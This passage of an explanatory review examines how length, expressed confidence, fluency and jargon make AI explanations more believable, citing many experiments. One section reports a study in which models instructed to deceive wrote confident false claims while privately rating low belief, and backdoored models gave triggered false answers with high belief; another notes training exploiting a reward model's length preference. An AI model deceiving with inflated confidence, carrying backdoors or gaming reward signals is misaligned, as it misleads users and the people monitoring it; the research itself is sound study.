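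Students in the tuition experiment were also giving opinions about a policy, so there was no correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually wants to know the answer, and in that respect is more like the students whose own fees might rise. Participants in experiments on AI explanations may be more like the other students. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, paid participants $5 or $8 to judge questions that somebody else had chosen. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much length sways people who need the answer, at least if those people know enough to judge the arguments.

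### The same arguments in more words

Wood and colleagues came closest to testing length alone. They kept the number of arguments at three and varied only the wording. Their long arguments averaged about 160 words and their short ones between 71 and 83. The long versions contained more detail but essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated them about as strong and as easy to understand as the short ones.

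The 120 students in the main experiment read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preserving the environment. Some read strong arguments, which cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read weak ones, including the claim that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to enjoy the environment. A week or two earlier, the students had listed facts they knew about preservation and things they had done for it, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by how many items they had listed.

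The table shows how many points, on a 15-point scale, longer wording and stronger arguments moved opinions toward the speaker's side. Each figure is the difference between two averages of the published group means.

| Items listed | Effect of longer wording | Effect of stronger arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Few (39 students) | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Some (41) | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Many (40) | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Students who listed little were more persuaded by the longer text (p < .05), even though it contained no additional arguments. Readers counting reasons therefore can't fully explain the effect of length. Students who listed a lot responded to argument quality and hardly at all to length. The negative figure for stronger arguments in the first row is not statistically significant.

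Wood and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the table. Length had a significant effect in only one of the three groups, but this does not establish that its effect differed between groups, and the direct test for such a difference was not significant (p < .17). Each combination of knowledge, length and argument quality had only 8 to 14 students.

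Overall, students rated the speaker as slightly more expert when the text was longer (p = .05). But students who had listed little, whose opinions length did change, rated the speaker's expertise at about 9.5 out of 15 with either text. Those who had listed a lot gave a rating of 10.4 with the long text and 8.2 with the short one, though length hardly changed their opinions. If length persuaded people by making the speaker look knowledgeable, one would expect the ratings to differ more in the group whose opinions changed. The groups are too small to rule that mechanism out, and readers may take length as a sign that the case is strong without thinking about the speaker at all.

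Steyvers and colleagues cite a finding that readers considered longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative even when they contained no more information. They conclude that their own participants judged explanations by superficial cues such as length. That is plausible, since most participants lacked the knowledge to judge them much more deeply. But the long AI explanations contained more reasoning than the short ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the additional reasoning or to the word count. Testing this would require padding AI explanations without adding any reasons.

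### Longer answers in chatbot ratings

People who compare chatbot answers often prefer the longer one. Companies collect many such comparisons to rank and train their models, so there is far more data on which answers people prefer than on which they believe. But a rater who prefers the longer answer may think that both are right or that both are wrong, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about why people accept false explanations.

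Human raters have a real but small preference for longer answers. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers that raters chose were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, but length alone could not predict the choice. Raters for *Cheems* (2025), a project on evaluating Chinese-language models, slightly favored the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. This reversal could mean that long texts tire or annoy readers, or that extremely long answers are worse.

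Language models that act as judges seem to have a stronger preference for longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked several models' answers to the same medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking, and of 1.7 to 3.0 places in simulated conversations. These estimates control for which model wrote the answer and the order in which the judge saw the answers. They do not show that the judges were wrong, because a longer medical answer may cover more of what matters.

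Length is also hard to separate from quality in human ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had human raters compare outputs deliberately produced at different levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Raters preferred the better output 66.9% of the time. They weren't just picking the longer text, since that would have given them a nearly perfect score, but the data can't show how much length influenced them. In a follow-up, 12 of the raters compared the best outputs with new, longer versions of the worse ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't isolate length either, because lengthening a text may also change its quality.

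Rankings can correct for length by treating it as a separate influence on each comparison:

log odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

The number c measures how much raters reward extra length, and is estimated from many comparisons in which the lengths vary. The corrected ranking uses only the quality terms. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its comparisons with chatbot B, which is log odds of 0.41, and the extra length of A's answers accounts for all 0.41. The corrected ranking would then place the two as equals.

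Correcting for length removes too much if longer answers are better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of length from reward models, which predict human ratings and supply the scores developers use to train chatbots. The paper still questions whether human preference should be entirely independent of length. Thorough answers with supporting evidence tend to be both longer and more useful, and some users ask for detail.

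Without a correction, training can amplify a mild preference for length. Researchers testing models for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings, found that a chatbot trained with their English reward model wrote much longer answers than were typical in the ratings data. They suspect that the reward model had learned the raters' preference for length and that the chatbot's training then exploited it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may in this way make explanations more convincing than they should be. In their experiment, the models wrote the long explanations with no limit on length, so their length may already have reflected what raters like.

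## Expressed confidence

Language models' statements of how sure they were affected people's confidence in the answers even more than the length of the explanation did. A model can state certainty in words, as in the false answer "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). (The capital is Port Vila.) It could also give a number, such as a 95% chance that the capital is Luganville, or write "The capital is Luganville" with no sign of doubt.

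Linguists call expressions such as "I'm sure" strengtheners and those such as "perhaps" weakeners, or hedges. Confidence given as a number is more precise, so its calibration is easier to check. But *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) notes that even experts often misread numbers and that people tend to find words more natural.

### Confident advisers

People tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to students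 and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls students thought the advisers had made.

Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. One adviser gave each stock a 70% chance and the other gave each a 95% chance. Only the first adviser's probabilities matched the results, but someone using the confidence heuristic would hire the second.

Confidence can make a speaker less credible once listeners learn of an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error did more damage to witnesses who had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a scenario in which two witnesses testify about a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses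 had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney propose that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they learn how well it matches a speaker's accuracy. Judging speakers by that match may take more skill than judging them by confidence alone. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited speakers whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

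People can correct for the heuristic only if they find out who was wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that people go back to relying on confidence when feedback is unavailable or hard to get. Chatbot users are often in that position. Nothing on the screen shows that Luganville is the wrong answer, and looking it up takes time, which users hoped to save by asking the chatbot.

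### Plain statements and certain ones

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wording almost in isolation. They asked 25 people in the United States about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the beginning of an imaginary AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's…". Participants could rely on the agent or choose to look up the answer later. They relied on about 10% of the answers that began with a weakener, and on nearly 90% of both the plain statements and the answers that began with a strengthener. Adding a strengthener such as "I'm certain" to a plain statement would therefore barely increase reliance.

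The participants had little besides the opening words to judge by, so these figures probably overstate how much wording matters in a full explanation. Plain statements were also already near 90%, so strengtheners could not have raised the figure much.

In another part of the study, participants got feedback after each of 50 questions. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. There were three groups of 25:

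- For one group, Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy. These participants made the right choice 97% of the time.
- For another, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 questions. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time on those 20 and only 86% on the other 30, although the wording was accurate again by then.
- For the third, Marvin gave five right answers with weakeners during the first 20 questions. Participants scored 66% on those 20 but 98% afterward.

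A few confident errors therefore did more lasting damage than a few needless hedges, which fits the experiments on witnesses. But even with feedback, people in the overconfident group relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out spammers, so typical users might learn more slowly.

### Why models seldom hedge

Plain statements matter because the models of that time rarely expressed doubt unless asked. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When they asked only the question, no more than about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When they also asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained weakeners, which express doubt. The wording was somewhat informative,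 since 68% of the answers with weakeners were wrong, but so were 47% of those with strengtheners.

Training on human ratings may have discouraged hedging. In the ratings data that Zhou and colleagues examined, weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) appeared in 5.0% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. The difference is small, but a reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 trained on human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while versions from before that training used more weakeners.

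### Hedges on medical answers

Before the experiment with the fictional system Theta, some of the same researchers had tested what happens when an AI system hedges. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The answers were otherwise identical across the three groups.

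The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and how often their own answer was correct. The figures are estimates from separate regressions, so they don't add up exactly.

| Group | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
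| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's accuracy (p < 0.01), while the improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People with no AI did best, but the AI was wrong half the time, so this result is weak evidence about AI help in general.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Yet people who saw first-person hedges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because the hedges prompted some of them to check. In that group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. Random hedges would be much less useful to people who can't check the answers.

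Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence is more complicated. The next table separates answers with a hedge from those without.

| Group | Right, no hedge | Right, hedged | Wrong, no hedge | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person hedges | 92.9% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |

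The first-person and impersonal groups agreed almost equally often with wrong answers that had a hedge. They differed mostly on wrong answers without one. The first-person group agreed with 56.4% of these and the impersonal group with 67.2%, about the same as people who never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" several times may have made people warier of the whole system. The first-person group was also less willing to use it again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording. The researchers hadn't planned to separate right and wrong answers, and they didn't test the difference between the two groups on unhedged wrong answers, so that difference may not hold up.

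### Assertive wording and missed errors

A confident tone might also stop people from noticing errors they are looking for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Paid raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

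| Instruction to the model | Texts raters marked as false | Texts researchers marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked fewer errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, although the researchers found more errors in the assertive texts. Raters marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

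The researchers' percentages are consistent with a sample of about 50 or 60 texts per row, with only 6 errors in the cautious texts and 14 in the assertive ones. The apparent rise in actual errors could therefore be due to chance. The fall in the raters' figures is more reliable because it is based on a few hundred texts.

These totals don't show how many real errors the raters caught, because they may have marked some true statements as false. Another test in the study suggests this happens. When a response answered the wrong question, raters marked more factual errors in it, even though being off the subject doesn't make a text false. A cautious tone may similarly have given a poor impression and made raters suspicious of everything. If so, an assertive tone makes people less suspicious of true and false statements alike.

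The instructions also changed the content of the texts. Hosking and colleagues observe that cautious texts tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual claims. A cleaner test would keep the claims the same and vary only how confidently they are worded. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes suitable material. A model wrote 50 versions of each answer, from highly confident to completely uncertain, for people to annotate.

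Hosking and colleagues also found a strong correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated its quality. But they measured assertiveness by asking raters how "assertive and persuasive" each text was. A good text is likely to be persuasive, so the wording of the question may have produced part of the correlation.

### Defending an answer without believing it

All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and none looked at models that were trying to mislead. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Confidently Deceptive*, using three newer models whose weights are public. They counted a response as deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead, not just a mistake. Another AI model judged this from the response and the reasoning behind it.

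The researchers asked each model to rate two things. Belief is how likely the model says its answer is to be correct. Commitment is how firmly it says it could defend the answer if someone challenged it. Both ratings run from 0.05 to 0.95, and the difference between them is

gap = commitment − belief

A speaker's expressed commitment to a claim usually matches their belief in it if they are sincere, but the two can differ when they are lying. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was asked for an enthusiastic blog post about how birds are government drones and told to answer falsely. It wrote that "the evidence is overwhelming" and made up a drop in bird sightings. It rated its commitment at 0.65 and its belief at 0.05.

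The table gives average ratings by Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in scenarios that put it under pressure to deceive.

| Response | Commitment | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceptive, no instruction to give a false answer | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Deceptive, no instruction to give a false answer | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Deceptive, told to give a false answer that appears honest | 0.42 | 0.07 |
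| Deceptive, also told to report the highest confidence it can justify | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Qwen was more committed to its deceptive answers than its belief in them warranted. But without an instruction to give false answers, both Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash, another of the three models, were less committed to deceptive answers than to other ones, although the paper's title could suggest the opposite. Qwen was as committed to its deceptive answers as to its non-deceptive ones only when the researchers asked it to report high confidence, and it may have given high ratings only because it was following that instruction.

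Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence. The training raised Qwen's commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.1 on two separate sets of questions but hardly changed its belief in those answers.

The belief ratings are hard to interpret when a question has no factual answer. Some scenarios were ethical dilemmas, such as whether an emergency doctor should save a famous scientist before a convicted criminal. If a model rates its own choice in such a dilemma "almost certainly incorrect", the rating may mean that the choice is immoral, or that it isn't the expected answer.

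### What readers of deceptive answers saw

Readers in the study saw neither rating, so commitment could affect them only through the text. Across 231 judgments, a model's commitment had a correlation of 0.32 with how confident readers thought the response sounded, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation. On a ten-point scale, readers rated the responses' confidence at 7.6 on average, while the models' own commitment averaged 6.6. Responses that readers judged deceptive sounded nearly as confident as the others (7.4 and 7.9), so tone would have been little help in spotting them.

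Asad and colleagues also showed readers two deceptive responses to the same prompt and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking or decision. Readers chose the response with higher commitment in 37 of 47 cases (79%; 95% confidence interval, 64% to 89%). This count excludes four ties and 13 pairs with equal commitment.

This doesn't show that confident wording persuaded them. In every pair, one response came from the original Qwen and the other from the version trained on unethical choices. That training may have changed the arguments, length or style as well as the commitment, and readers may have preferred any of those. Most of the pairs came from ethical dilemmas, where being influenced is different from believing a false fact. Because both responses in every pair were deceptive, the comparison can't show whether higher commitment makes it harder to tell deceptive responses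 from honest ones. Testing the effect of wording would have required varying the expressed confidence of a single false answer and asking readers whether they believed it.

The belief ratings might be more useful to readers than tone. When Qwen hadn't been asked for false answers, low belief separated its deceptive responses from its other responses with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two sets of questions. Asad and colleagues propose low belief as a signal for people who monitor AI systems, but they didn't test whether showing readers the ratings would help.

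Belief ratings can help readers spot a falsehood only if the model rates it as unlikely. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer wrongly whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. A model that has made a mistake might also rate its false answer highly, which would give readers more reason to accept it.

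### When a hedge helps

Hedges help readers who can't check an answer only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that about 55% of the models' answers were wrong, and that hedges appeared on roughly 17% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

Suppose someone reads 100 such answers and, like the people who saw Marvin's opening words, relies on 90% of those without a hedge and 10% of those with one. They would accept about 37 right answers and 42 wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, would be 53%, compared with 55% if the models had never hedged. Hedges this weakly related to errors would hardly protect even readers who took every hedge seriously. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording can protect readers better when it matches the model's internal confidence more closely.

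A deceptive text can also use hedges to persuade. Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could add expressions of uncertainty to false answers for this purpose. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that human advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. Someone defending the false claim that a plane's black box is black might use this tactic by admitting to being unsure when airlines adopted the paint, then stating the color as a fact.

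The same paper reports that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone found signs that students who enjoy thinking hard tended to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. So it is unclear whether careful readers would be better or worse than other readers at resisting a strategic hedge.

The medical experiment found little evidence that hedging some answers makes people trust the others too much. People who saw hedges agreed with unhedged wrong answers no more often than people who saw none, apart from a difference of 0.2 points in the impersonal group. They agreed somewhat more with unhedged right answers. But each hedge came at the start of an answer and applied to the answer itself, so the experiment didn't test a false explanation with hedged minor details and a confidently stated conclusion.

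The choice of hedge could matter too. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that "probably" persuades people more than "possibly", and "I feel like" more than "it feels like". A writer could therefore hedge a false claim with "I think it's probably" and lose less persuasive force than with "it's possibly", while still having an excuse if someone notices the error. A few participants in the medical experiment suspected the AI of hedging strategically. One thought it expressed uncertainty "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

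## Ease of reading and technical vocabulary

People are slightly more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read, so plain wording should make a false explanation more convincing. Technical terms make a text harder to read, but they can also make its writer seem expert. A sentence can use technical terms and still be easy to read, like the one in GPT-3's black-box explanation that mentioned "corrosion-proof aluminium paint".

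### How ease passes for truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a text. To test whether it affects belief, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged statements true more often when the color stood out.

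Schwarz later proposed that people hold informal theories about what mental ease means. Familiar information is easy to take in, and much of what people have heard before is true, so ease that comes from familiarity is a reasonable sign of truth. People make a mistake when they draw the same conclusion from ease that comes from something else, such as the color of the letters.

The effect of color was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If people's ratings of how true a statement seems follow a bell curve, a statement that 50% of them would accept in a faint color would be accepted by about 55% in a clear one. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process and has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies. On the same assumption, repetition would raise acceptance from 50% to 69%. But someone who recognizes a repeated statement may also think that a second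 source has confirmed it, so not all of that increase need come from easier processing.

These experiments used single sentences that gave no supporting reasons. A hundred-word explanation gives readers much more content to judge, so its color or typeface probably matters even less.

### Four kinds of ease

A text can be hard to read for several reasons, and only some of them have anything to do with whether it is right.

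| Kind of ease | A text that lacks it | Can it help a reader spot a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Pale gray letters on a white page | No |
| Simple wording | "Utilize" where "use" would do | Hardly |
| Correct grammar | Misspellings and unfinished sentences | Yes, if careless writers make more slips |
| Coherence | A remark about measles as proof of a claim about Pfizer's vaccine | Yes, because the reasons may not support the verdict |

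Much of the research concerns how clearly people can see or hear something. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, typefaces, handwriting, recording clarity and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A chatbot usually displays right and wrong answers in the same clear type, so legibility is unlikely to make one more convincing than the other.

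Coherence depends on what the sentences mean, so a reader who is confused by the remark about measles is reacting to a real flaw, even if they notice only that the text is hard to follow. Several of the invalid texts in the main experiment were off topic, so part of the apparent effect of logical validity could be due to how easy the texts were to read.

Researchers usually measure reading difficulty with formulas that ignore coherence. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

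grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula gives a string of short, unrelated sentences a low grade level, so they count as easy to read. It also doesn't distinguish technical terms from other long words.

### Clean prose from careless sources

Readers could once treat bad grammar as a sign that a writer might be careless. Suppose that 40% of explanations by careless writers contain an obvious slip, compared with 5% of those by careful writers. A slip then multiplies the odds that the writer was careless by 40 ÷ 5, or 8. A text without one multiplies those odds by 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63, so it is weak evidence that the writer was careful.

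Language models seldom misspell words or write muddled sentences, whether their answers are right or wrong. If these mistakes are equally rare in both cases, clean prose is not evidence that an answer is right. Readers who still treat it as a sign of care will be reassured for no reason. The same applies when a human propagandist uses a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites evidence that fluency affects people most when it surprises them, so if every answer from a chatbot reads smoothly, smoothness is unlikely to make one answer seem truer than another. It could still give the chatbot an advantage over a knowledgeable person who writes badly. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, point out that people also tend to like things more when they can perceive them easily. That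 might make people more willing to keep using the chatbot. These predictions are based on experiments with other material, and testing them would require giving people the same AI explanations with and without slips in the writing.

### Needlessly long words

Three experiments suggest that complicated language makes an essay sound less valid or intelligent. Yet of 110 Stanford undergraduates whom Oppenheimer polled, 86.4% said they had used it to make an essay sound more so.

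In Oppenheimer's first experiment, students read an extract from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. For the most complex version, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The second experiment used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. The third used a sociology abstract in its original form and in a version with short words in place of the long ones.

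| Text | Readers | Rating | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application essay | 70, across three versions | Confidence in admitting the applicant (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, named as author | 39 for both Descartes rows | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author not named | | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 4.26 |

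The third experiment addresses the objection to the first that a thesaurus picks words that don't quite fit. If that explained the first result, mechanical replacement should have made the sociology abstract worse too, but readers thought its author more intelligent when shorter words replaced the long ones.

Oppenheimer reports p < 0.05 for all three experiments, but the test statistics correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. For the application essays, a separate test of whether ratings fell steadily as complexity rose gives a p-value of about 0.04. The results all point in the same direction, which makes them more convincing together than any one alone.

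Readers in these experiments judged the writer and didn't say whether they believed a claim. A person can find an author pompous and still accept the facts. In a later experiment, Oppenheimer found that readers rely less on ease of reading when the difficulty has an obvious but irrelevant cause, and may even overcorrect for it. This could matter for technical subjects, because readers may attribute a confusing explanation of how vaccines are made to the chemistry rather than to the writer.

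### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether scientific material can make an explanation seem better without improving it. One of their topics was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, while a bad one was circular, stating only that people make more mistakes when judging what others know.

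Some participants read a version of the explanation which added that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This locates the error in the brain without explaining why it happens. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the added material mostly restated the description in neuroscience terms. It still raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience course gave to bad explanations, but it did not raise the ratings of 48 experts.

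Later work supports the effect but suggests it is modest. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a small but clear effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing the material was or gave a jury's verdict. Accepting a wrong answer is closer to being convinced than to being satisfied, so the average effect may overstate how much irrelevant science makes a false explanation more convincing.

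Väth and colleagues also report a study in which 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, Germany, each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here, adding neuroscience barely raised the bad explanation's rating but lowered the good one's a lot, shrinking the gap between them from 0.87 points to 0.21. Students were therefore worse at telling good from bad when both explanations mentioned the brain. This result comes from one topic, and the ratings varied a good deal from year to year. In an online experiment with 18 topics and 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. They found no significant difference between its effects on good and bad explanations.

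### Length, jargon or smaller parts

In the 2008 experiment, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so people might have preferred them for their length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience by writing long and short versions of explanations with and without neuroscience. They had 381 students and online workers rate how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to 3.

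| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Good instead of circular | +0.71 |
| With neuroscience instead of without | +0.23 |
| Long instead of short | +0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each had an effect of their own, and the quality of the explanation mattered about three times as much as either.

Neuroscience impaired people's judgment more when another group had to choose between a good and a bad explanation. They picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. They could also call the two equal, so guessing would give 33%. Most of the drop came from the undergraduates. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another dismissed similar material as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

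In a third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared the plain terms "brain scans" and "visual area" with technical ones such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Explanations with either wording averaged about 0.29, while those without neuroscience averaged −0.03, so the technical terms seemed to add nothing beyond the plain ones. But with about 85 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.15, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of jargon.

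If neither length nor jargon accounts for the appeal of neuroscience, the reason may be that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins and Weisberg tested this across several sciences, for example by adding chemistry to explanations in biology. According to Penn Almanac's *People prefer reductive explanations*, the added detail raised ratings of both good and logically flawed explanations. Weisberg called the increase a "bump" and said people still rated the good explanations above the bad ones.

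### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on technical vocabulary, with 6,698 participants in all. Earlier studies had found conflicting evidence on whether jargon makes explanations seem better or worse to readers. Cruz and Lombrozo suspected that the effect depends on how complete the explanation is.

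One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as light. Partial explanations fell between the two. The researchers either added jargon, such as a mention of colliding "charged leptons", or replaced plain words with it. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the table shows how jargon changed the average rating.

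| Explanation | Jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Circular | In place of plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Partial | Added | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| Partial | In place of plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added | −0.08 | −0.55 |
| Complete | In place of plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Replacing plain words with jargon in a circular explanation made people more satisfied with it, even though they found it harder to understand. Adding jargon while keeping the plain sentence raised satisfaction the most and barely reduced comprehensibility, because people could still read the plain sentence. Partial and complete explanations gained nothing from jargon. Even with jargon, circular explanations scored roughly a point below complete ones without it. Changes of 0.10 or less could be due to chance.

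Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Participants rated explanations with jargon as having fewer gaps, especially when the explanations were circular. This is limited support, because "has gaps" and "is satisfying" are close to opposites and people rated both on the same page. Stronger evidence is that jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but raised satisfaction only for the circular ones. Apparent expertise therefore can't be the whole reason jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying.

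Technical terms can make an explanation more satisfying even when they are meaningless. In one experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced "hydrolysis" with the made-up word "dryholysis", and satisfaction still rose by about 0.4 points. It rose by about 0.3 points when each person saw a mock social media post either with an invented term or without one. Real terms raised it by 0.8 points in an experiment where people rated one explanation with jargon and one without. The 0.3-point increase may be the best guide to chatbots, because their users usually see only one version of an explanation.

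The idea of a filled gap would also explain the neuroscience result. A plain phrase such as "visual area" already seems to supply a cause, so there is no missing cause for "parietal lobe" to fill in.

Jargon impressed people less after they had tried to explain the topic themselves. Before the attempt, circular explanations with jargon scored about 1.1 points higher than those without, and afterward about 0.5 points higher. In a subsample of people who wrote good explanations, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Most people had apparently found the terms satisfying without learning to use them. These written explanations are the closest the experiments come to testing understanding, because the comprehensibility ratings measure only how well people thought they understood.

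### Persuasive AI text is harder to read than human chat

Research on AI persuasion has mostly measured reading difficulty without controlling it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-option quiz questions while chatting with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong.

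A second study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. The table compares how the three kinds of persuader wrote.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per chat | 69.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Share of difficult words | 26% | 28% | 18% |
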